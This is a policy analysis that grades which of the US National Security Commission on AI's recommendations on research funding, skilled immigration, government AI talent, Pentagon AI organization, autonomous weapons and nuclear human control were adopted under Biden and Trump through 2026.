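A Senate bill to establish NAIRR, S. 2714, cited the task force's report but did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Without waiting for Congress, Biden had ordered the National Science Foundation (NSF) to start a pilot through Executive Order 14110. The pilot opened in January 2024 with computing time and other help from federal agencies and private companies. Such a pilot can help researchers right away, but it depends on what its partners choose to give.

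The NAIRR pilot continued after the executive order ended. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported NAIRR, and NSF then invited bids to run a permanent operations center. However, the administration's fiscal 2026 budget proposed cutting NSF's AI research funding from about $890 million to $517 million, according to NITRD figures. As of 2026, NAIRR operates on a much smaller scale than the task force planned, so the recommendation was partly adopted.

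### The National Technology Foundation

The commission thought the government was good at funding basic science but lacked an agency for the next stage, when researchers turn a discovery into a working technology. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) called for a National Technology Foundation that would accept more risk, invest heavily in people and ideas, and help move technology from the laboratory to the market. It would have operated alongside NSF and DARPA.

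Congress placed the work within NSF rather than create the proposed foundation. NSF opened a Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships in March 2022, and the CHIPS and Science Act wrote it into law that August. The directorate has much the same purpose as the proposed foundation, but it shares NSF's leadership and competes with the rest of the agency for money. Its part in AI was modest at first, at $102 million of the $734 million request in NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a budget document for fiscal 2023.

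Congress partly adopted this recommendation, but the commission deserves little of the credit. Schumer and Senator Todd Young introduced the Endless Frontier Act in May 2020, ten months before the final report. Their bill would have created a technology directorate within NSF, which is closer to what Congress eventually did than the commission's proposal was.

### What the executive could do about immigration

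The commission called immigration reform a national security matter. NSCAI's *The Talent Competition* assigns each proposal to Congress or the executive branch, and the results differed depending on which was responsible.

| The commission's request | Who could act | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer and broader standards for O-1 visas | Executive | New guidance in January 2022, with the formal threshold unchanged | Partly adopted |
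| Use the International Entrepreneur Rule, which lets founders stay for a limited period | Executive | Biden's officials dropped a plan to abolish the rule in May 2021 | Adopted |
| Green cards for foreign STEM PhD graduates of American universities | Congress | A broader exemption passed the House but not the Senate | Not adopted |
| Double employment-based green cards to 280,000 a year | Congress | The basic limit stayed at 140,000 | Not adopted |
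| New visas for entrepreneurs and emerging technologies | Congress | No law followed | Not adopted |

The O-1A, a version of the O-1 visa, temporarily admits people of "extraordinary ability" in science, business, education or athletics. It has no annual limit, unlike the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, which most companies could get only through a lottery for 85,000 places a year. But O-1A applicants had to meet three of eight vague criteria, such as original work of major significance. The commission wanted officials to explain the criteria, accept achievements in industry as well as in universities, and begin the longer process of lowering the threshold.

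In January 2022 the immigration service published guidance with examples of how STEM PhD graduates could qualify for O-1A visas. Use of the visa by people in STEM rose by 33 percent over the next two years. The commission's report plausibly had some influence on the guidance, because the timing and content fit the commission's request well and Sullivan had cited the report on the need for talent six months before the guidance came out.

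The service also issued guidance on how STEM graduates could qualify for a national interest waiver, for instance by working on a critical technology. An employer normally has to sponsor a green card applicant and show that it could not find a suitable American worker. The waiver lets people with advanced degrees apply for themselves if their work is important enough to the country.

Waivers then became much more common. In fiscal 2019 they accounted for about 9 percent of the petitions the service approved for STEM professionals in the advanced-degree category (5,600 of 59,950). By fiscal 2023 they accounted for 37 percent (21,240 of 57,150).

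Applicants changed how they applied between the two years, but comparing those years can't establish how much of the change the guidance caused. Other things happened in between, including a pandemic and technology layoffs that made employer sponsorship less dependable. A stronger test would track monthly approvals and compare STEM applicants with those in fields the guidance did not mention.

The rise in waivers did not mean that more scientists could settle in the country. Total STEM approvals fell by 2,800, as approvals without a waiver dropped from 54,350 to 35,910. Many people who would once have needed an employer seem to have applied on their own. That gave them more freedom to change jobs, which the commission also wanted. But an approved petition only gives an applicant a place in the queue for a green card, and the guidance could not raise the annual limit on green cards.

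### The failed green-card exemptions

The commission's boldest immigration proposal was to give a green card to every foreign student who earned a STEM doctorate at an accredited American university, had a job offer in the field and passed a security check. These graduates would not count against the annual green card limits.

In February 2022 the House passed a broader version in Section 80303 of the America COMPETES Act, its draft of what became the CHIPS and Science Act. The section covered master's degrees as well as doctorates and included graduates of some foreign universities. Applicants still needed an approved petition in one of two high-skilled categories, and those with a master's degree needed an employer in a critical industry. The Senate did not take up the section, and negotiators left it out of the final law that August.

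Supporters had meanwhile turned to the annual defense bill, the NDAA. Representative Zoe Lofgren proposed an amendment to the NDAA for 2023, covering only people with doctorates in fields critical to national security. The amendment had support from both parties, but the House Rules Committee decided it was not budget-neutral and did not allow a vote. The Pentagon's request for a way to admit essential scientists never reached a vote either.

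Smaller proposals also failed. The House had passed a plan in its defense bills for 2021 and 2022 to admit 10 defense researchers in the first year and eventually 100 a year. Negotiators removed it both times, which suggests that the program's size was not the main obstacle.

A serious objection to the commission's focus on doctorates is that an exemption would go largely to people who would have stayed anyway. About 77 percent of people who earned STEM doctorates in the United States between 2000 and 2015 were still living there when surveyed later. By one estimate, only 23 percent of foreign master's students join the American workforce, so the House bill, which also covered them, might have kept more people who would otherwise have left.

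But if waits for green cards keep growing, the share of past graduates who stayed is a poor guide to how many current ones will. *Written Testimony of Jeremy Neufeld* (2026) cites research in which each extra year of waiting for a green card lowered the share of new PhDs who stayed by more than 5 percentage points. Neufeld directs immigration policy at the Institute for Progress, which favors more skilled immigration. Citizenship also matters for defense work, even when a scientist is certain to stay, because security clearances generally require it. Visa guidance cannot grant citizenship, and a green card is the usual first step toward it. About 85 percent of the high-skilled immigrants on Pentagon projects are naturalized citizens.

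### The academy and the reserve corps

The commission proposed a U.S. Digital Service Academy, a civilian counterpart to the military academies. Students would take a four-year degree with internships at agencies and technology companies, then owe the government five years of work, according to Federal News Network. They would enter at GS-7, a junior grade on the federal pay scale. People with established careers could instead join a National Reserve Digital Corps and commit to five years of part-time government work.

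Congress created neither. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, met with technology officials and outside experts in October 2021 to discuss what an academy should look like, and reported on the discussion in *Digital Services*. The defense law for 2023 set up a Pentagon program with a similar name, the Cyber and Digital Service Academy, but it offers scholarships at existing universities.

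The Biden administration adopted neither the academy nor the reserve corps, choosing quicker methods instead. In August 2021 it announced the U.S. Digital Corps, which offered two-year government fellowships to early-career technologists. Unlike members of the similarly named reserve corps, the fellows worked full-time and had no continuing duty to return. Executive Order 14110 then began a hiring drive that had brought in more than 200 AI specialists by the summer of 2024. Fellowships and direct hiring could fill jobs within months, whereas an academy would have needed at least four years to produce its first graduates. But a later administration can drop a hiring drive much more easily than it can close a university.

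The commission's education plan did not become law either. The commission proposed a second National Defense Education Act, modeled on the 1958 law passed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The new act would have funded 25,000 undergraduate scholarships, 5,000 doctoral fellowships and 500 postdoctoral posts over five years, at a cost of $7.2 billion. It would also have supported after-school programs and teacher training. The scholarships, fellowships and posts alone would have cost about $1.4 billion a year, more than four times the $328 million that NITRD estimates federal agencies spent on education and training across all of computing in 2025. Trump requested $151 million for such education and training in 2026.

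### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two years after the commission closed. Several parts match the commission's requests, especially the NAIRR pilot and the hiring drive. On immigration, the order told the State Department to reconsider which exchange visitors must go home for two years after their stay. It told Homeland Security to clarify which research employers are exempt from the H-1B limit. It also had the Labor Department ask the public whether AI jobs belonged on its list of occupations with too few American workers. Employers hiring for listed occupations can skip part of the green card process.

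Other parts of the order dealt with dangers from the models. It required companies to tell the government when they trained exceptionally powerful models and to share the results of safety tests. It also called for screening of synthetic DNA purchases, so that AI would not make it easier to produce a biological weapon, and for ways to label AI-generated content. The commission had wanted thorough testing of the systems the government used, but it gave much less attention to overseeing private developers. ChatGPT appeared 20 months after the commission's final report, and much of the order was a response to the public concern that followed. The commission therefore deserves more credit for the order's sections on talent and research than for its safety rules.

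Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later told agencies to review what they had done under it. The reporting duty for AI companies ended. Measures with a separate legal basis lasted longer. In December 2024, the State Department had issued its shorter list of exchange visitors who must return home. Homeland Security's H-1B rule took effect three days before the revocation, and the January 2022 visa guidance did not depend on the order. Trump's budget office also kept the role of chief AI officer, which Biden had required agencies to fill.

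The hiring drive was more vulnerable to the change of administration. Mass dismissals in early 2025 fell heavily on employees in their probationary period, who included many of the new specialists. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced its own program, the U.S. Tech Force, to bring about 1,000 technologists into government for two years. Its design is closer to that of Biden's Digital Corps than to either of the commission's proposals.

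### Immigration policy since 2025

Trump's immigration policy has moved away from the commission's advice. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B workers who enter from abroad. The fee does not apply to foreign students who change status inside the country, the largest source of skilled immigrants, but laboratories and hospitals that recruit overseas must pay it. Neufeld calculates that the fee would probably have kept out 14,000 PhDs and 5,000 physicians whom employers exempt from the H-1B limit hired from abroad between 2017 and 2022. The exempt employers include the kinds of research employers that Biden's H-1B rule had tried to help.

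Since 2026 the H-1B lottery has given better odds to workers who are senior within their occupation, which puts recent graduates of American universities at a disadvantage. Neufeld points out that a mid-career acupuncturist earning $68,000 would have better odds than a young pediatric surgeon earning $260,000. The commission had hoped to make the H-1B less important by giving employers an easier route to green cards, but green cards are now pending for more than a million approved petitions.

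New foreign enrollment at American universities fell by 17 percent in 2025. The figure covers all subjects and does not isolate the effect of any one policy. But most skilled immigrants first arrive as students, so a lasting decline would eventually reduce the supply of researchers. The commission had wanted to draw talent away from China. In March 2026 China adopted a five-year plan that includes an immigration system for attracting leading foreign researchers.

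## Military use, human control of weapons and the 2024 memorandum

Biden's officials followed more of the commission's military advice than of its proposals on research funding and green cards, which depended more on new laws. They reorganized the Pentagon's AI work, kept the existing policy on autonomous weapons, and obtained a statement from China on nuclear weapons that the commission had doubted China would make. They did not finish the technical foundations that the commission wanted in place by 2025. Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI went beyond the commission's advice on civil liberties and on companies that build the most advanced models, but Trump replaced it in June 2026.

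### The Pentagon's organization, money and staff

Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, explained the military plan to reporters in April 2021, in a briefing transcribed in Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He began with a proposed steering committee on emerging technology, which the deputy secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking official in national intelligence would chair together. They would set priorities, find missing resources and remove bureaucratic obstacles. Work complained that the Pentagon's last list of key technologies had ten entries, which to him meant it had no priorities.

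He also asked for:

- a common digital system through which everyone in the department could reach software, trained models, data and computing power
- $8 billion a year for AI research, and at least 3.4 percent of the budget for science and technology
- an AI team at every combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as cyber
- a fund to help small AI companies survive between a prototype and a regular contract
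- a digital corps, modeled on the military's medical corps

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told the commission's July 2021 summit that the Defense Department had more than 600 AI efforts under way, many more than a year before. He planned to invest nearly $1.5 billion in the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center over five years, Federal News Network reported. He also called AI a top priority in a request for $112 billion in research and development, but only about a quarter of that was for emerging technologies of any kind.

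Some of the department's new programs resembled what Work had requested. In June 2021 the department had started an AI and data initiative that sent technical teams to the combatant commands, and a reserve fund for experiments, not limited to AI, meant to turn promising technology into prototypes. Austin promised new career paths for technologists and technical skills in basic training, and complained that some troops left homes full of modern electronics to work on "virtually obsolete laptops", according to Breaking Defense's *SecDef Austin Commits US To ‘Responsible AI’*.

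The commission's recommendation on research funding was probably not adopted. By NITRD's estimate, the Pentagon's spending on unclassified AI research in 2025 reached only about a tenth of the commission's target, and classified programs would have to be very large to close that gap. The JAIC had a budget of about $0.3 billion a year, but most of its work was getting AI into use.

Austin also committed the department to "responsible AI", under which its systems must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. He promised to fix or even disable any system that did not behave as intended. The commission supported these principles, but they can't be credited to it because the Pentagon had already adopted them in 2020.

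In December 2021 Austin's deputy, Kathleen Hicks, announced the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which reported to her and absorbed the JAIC, the department's chief data officer and a team of software specialists. Robert Work had wanted the JAIC to become the department's "AI accelerator", and the CDAO took on that job along with responsibility for data.

In August 2025 the Pentagon placed the office under the under secretary for research and engineering. This ended the direct reporting line to the deputy secretary that Congress had given the JAIC on the commission's advice. In November 2026 the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the mission is unchanged and existing programs continue.

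### A steering committee in the 2026 defense law

In the NDAA for 2026, Congress returned to the idea of a steering committee and ordered the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee. Its chairs are the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, two of the three leaders Work named. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe its main task as preparing the department for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems about as capable as people across most mental work. The committee must also assess what rivals are doing and how to counter them.

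This revives only part of the commission's proposal. The missing third chair was supposed to coordinate the Pentagon with the intelligence agencies. The new committee has no staff or budget, has to meet only once every three months, and closes at the end of 2027. Its main task is to report to Congress by 31 January 2027, whereas Work's committee was meant to direct resources across all emerging technologies.

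The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee. Senator Jim Banks had asked for a staff briefing on it in March. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up, although the law does not require an announcement. They warn that busy leaders may delegate the work to subordinates who can draft a report but can't settle disputes between departments.

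### Whether the Pentagon was ready by 2025

In Section 247 of the NDAA for 2022, Congress required the Secretary of Defense to report every year for two years on each of the commission's military recommendations. The text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, called for a timeline and a list of needed resources for every recommendation he accepted, and a justification for every one he rejected. He also had to brief congressional committees on progress and spending.

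These reports would be the best evidence of what the Pentagon adopted from the commission. But the law required the Secretary to send them to the defense committees and did not require him to publish them. The reporting requirement also ended in December 2023, so the reports could not show whether the department was ready two years later.

In June 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that the Defense Department had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. In December it reported that the department had not formally defined or identified its AI workforce. Work had wanted to start by identifying those people. He had told reporters that the department needed to know who its digital experts were before it could put them in the right jobs.

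The commission had wanted these foundations in place by 2025, but evidence from that year and after suggests they were still incomplete. In March 2025, *Atlantic Council Commission on Software-Defined Warfare* (McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin 2025) was still asking for better data, compatible software, modern test facilities and a trained software staff. SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition* called the armed services' progress uneven, though SCSP, Schmidt's organization, was also arguing for a new command to fix the problem. In June 2026 Trump gave national security agencies 90 days to plan adequate access to computing and 120 days to start exchanging data and models.

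Use of AI has spread anyway. The CDAO set up a task force for GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, and *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that it was already streamlining work for units such as the 82nd Airborne Division. But under the NDAA for 2026, the department has until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models and until January 2028 to assess the major systems. The Pentagon began using AI widely before it had the common testing and data that the commission considered the foundation for this, so the 2025 goal counts as partly adopted.

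In one respect, the Pentagon now plans to go further than the commission, which proposed teams inside existing commands. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. It should reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Congress must authorize a new command of this kind.

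### The case against banning autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when it issued Directive 3000.09. As FAS noted at the time, the directive defines them as weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves once activated. It does not forbid them, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding.

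The commission endorsed this policy in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. It held that a human must authorize an attack on a target or group of targets, but that the weapon could then complete the remaining steps alone while the human stayed accountable. A weapon that spends a long time in a city may need frequent human authorization, while one underwater or in space may need much less. The commissioners thought requiring approval of every step could push commanders toward less precise, unguided weapons.

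The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons for three reasons. States had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Nobody could verify compliance, because inspectors would need to see the code inside other countries' weapons at short notice. And Russia and China would probably make empty promises, so a treaty would mainly restrain the countries that obey international law.

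Critics feared that this position would feed an arms race. States that expect their rivals to deploy faster weapons have a reason to skip tests and leave people less time to decide. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, an account of the final report, noted that many in the human rights and arms control community also doubted that fully autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war.

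The commission acknowledged many of the dangers, warning that competition could push states to field untested systems and that automated forces could escalate a conflict by accident. It proposed reducing those risks without a ban, through talks with Russia and China, common standards with allies, and research into verification and into features that stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming a weapon. It was also open to future limits on particular types of weapon once compliance could be verified.

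This reply is convincing on verification, since it's hard to imagine Russia, China or the United States opening weapons code to foreign inspectors. Definitions also remain a problem. Tan (2026) finds still no agreement on what the term covers in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. But the American rule has a similar weakness, because the Pentagon has never clearly defined "appropriate levels of human judgment".

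The commission was less persuasive in assuming that American procedures would withstand the pressure it saw acting on others. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth said that "speed wins" and that the department should worry more about moving too slowly than about "imperfect alignment". The commission had based its confidence in American weapons largely on rigorous testing, but the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

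### Autonomous weapons policy since 2021

The commission had judged the existing procedures adequate, and Biden's officials kept to that position. They revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023 but left its core unchanged, including a waiver that lets the deputy secretary skip the senior review when the military need is urgent. The policy was already ten years old, and the administration did not need the commission's advice to keep it.

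In February 2023 the State Department launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. It calls for testing, trained operators, legal reviews and the ability to shut down systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. The declaration comes close to the international standards of practice that the commission wanted developed with allies, but it is not legally binding and has no way to check whether signatories comply.

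Congress has been watching the directive more closely. Since 2024, Congress has required the Pentagon to explain any changes to the directive and to report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves. The NDAA for 2026 added a requirement to disclose each waiver within 30 days. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the next defense law goes further. It would require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, records of how it selected targets, and a database of failures and near misses. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and this combination of controls and wider use is very close to the commission's own.

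Trump separately ordered an update to the directive by early September 2026, but as of early December no reliable public report of a new version had appeared. In October, Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that the role of human judgment in military operations is already shrinking fast (Global Issues, *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare*, 2026).

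### Human control of nuclear weapons

The commission asked the United States to declare publicly that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, to repeat this in the next Nuclear Posture Review (the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy), and to press Russia and China for the same promise. It was open to other uses of AI in the nuclear system, and thought AI could help with early warning and with weeding out false alarms.

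Nobody could verify promises not to automate nuclear launches, but the commission argued that they would still help, because a country that trusts its rivals to keep them has less reason to automate its own launches. The commission had doubts about both Russia and China. Russia had reportedly once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorization, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that their government would make such a promise.

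In the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This wording is slightly broader than the commission's because it also covers the information on which a president acts. The commission had named the review as the place for the pledge, so it has a better claim to credit here than on most military questions, although the pledge only confirmed existing policy. Britain and France made a similar commitment in 2022.

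The commission had asked for a regular dialogue with China on strategic security that would include military officials and cover the risk of accidental escalation. American and Chinese diplomats held their governments' first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They discussed AI risks in general and announced no agreement, and the two sides did not meet again in that format before Biden left office. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

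| The commission's request | What the Biden administration did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Declare that only humans can authorize nuclear use | Said so in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Adopted |
| Seek the same promise from China | Obtained a joint statement in November 2024 | Adopted |
| Seek the same promise from Russia | Obtained none | Not adopted in effect |
| Start a security dialogue with China that covers military AI | Held one round of general AI talks | Partly adopted |
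| Develop standards for military AI with allies | Led the 2023 political declaration | Adopted |

Biden and Xi made the Lima statement at a meeting nine weeks before Biden left office, and neither country has to prove its compliance. The statement was still more than the commission had expected from China. The first version of the 2023 declaration had also included a passage on human control of nuclear weapons, but the State Department dropped the passage from the version that other countries endorsed that November.

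The Senate committee's draft would turn the American pledge into law by prohibiting AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill.

### What the 2024 memorandum added

Biden signed the National Security Memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024. Executive Order 14110 had called for it, so the commission was at most an indirect source. A central idea of both the memorandum and the commission was that national security agencies should adopt AI quickly and in a way the public could trust. In *The Final Report*, the commission said it believed intelligence work would gain more from rapid adoption than any other national security mission.

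A companion framework dealt with testing and civil liberties. The commission had proposed risk assessments, audits and a right of redress, but had left legal restrictions to a future task force. The framework went further by listing forbidden uses. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to remove humans from critical nuclear decisions. For other high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system and keep trained people in charge.

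EPIC had found that the commission's report lacked limits like these, so the framework went further than the commission had advised. But the executive branch set these rules for itself. Agencies could waive some of the safeguards for high-impact uses, and a later president could cancel the whole framework without asking Congress.

The memorandum's largest addition concerned frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) and their developers. It made the AI Safety Institute, part of the government's civilian standards agency, the main contact for companies willing to have their models tested. The institute would check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological or chemical weapon. Biden also told the intelligence agencies to help protect AI developers from foreign spies. The commission's report had treated private companies mostly as suppliers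 and sources of innovation.

### Trump's replacement

The memorandum lasted less than 20 months. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance. The official reason, given in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), was that the old policy was outdated and had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

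| Subject | Commission, 2021 | Biden, 2024 | Trump, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test government systems thoroughly | Also test companies' frontier models, by agreement | National security agencies develop standard tests, and contracts can enforce requirements |
| Civil liberties | Assessments, audits and redress | Specific forbidden uses | General bans on unlawful surveillance, censorship and ideological bias |
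| AI companies | Buy more commercial AI | Protect developers and test their models | Use several suppliers, none of which can switch a system off |
| Nuclear use | Humans must authorize it | Humans must stay in the loop | No mention in the public text |

Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy in Biden's Pentagon, sees more continuity than change in the new memorandum, because both presidents made human commanders responsible for what AI does. But he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry the policy out. EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies get little guidance on how to protect constitutional rights. EPIC has the better case on civil liberties, because a list of forbidden uses gives officials more direction than a general duty to obey the law does.

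On other subjects, Trump moved closer to the commission's recommendations. He ordered shared computing, a test range, a training curriculum and a reserve of AI experts from outside government, similar to the commission's National Reserve Digital Corps. Many of these orders had deadlines in September or October 2026.

The ban on off switches followed a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to drop contract terms that barred its use in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The commission had urged the Pentagon to rely more on commercial AI. That reliance had a drawback, because a supplier could have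 its own views on how the military should use its product. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues that neither companies nor the executive branch should settle such limits alone. He wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into the coming defense and intelligence laws.
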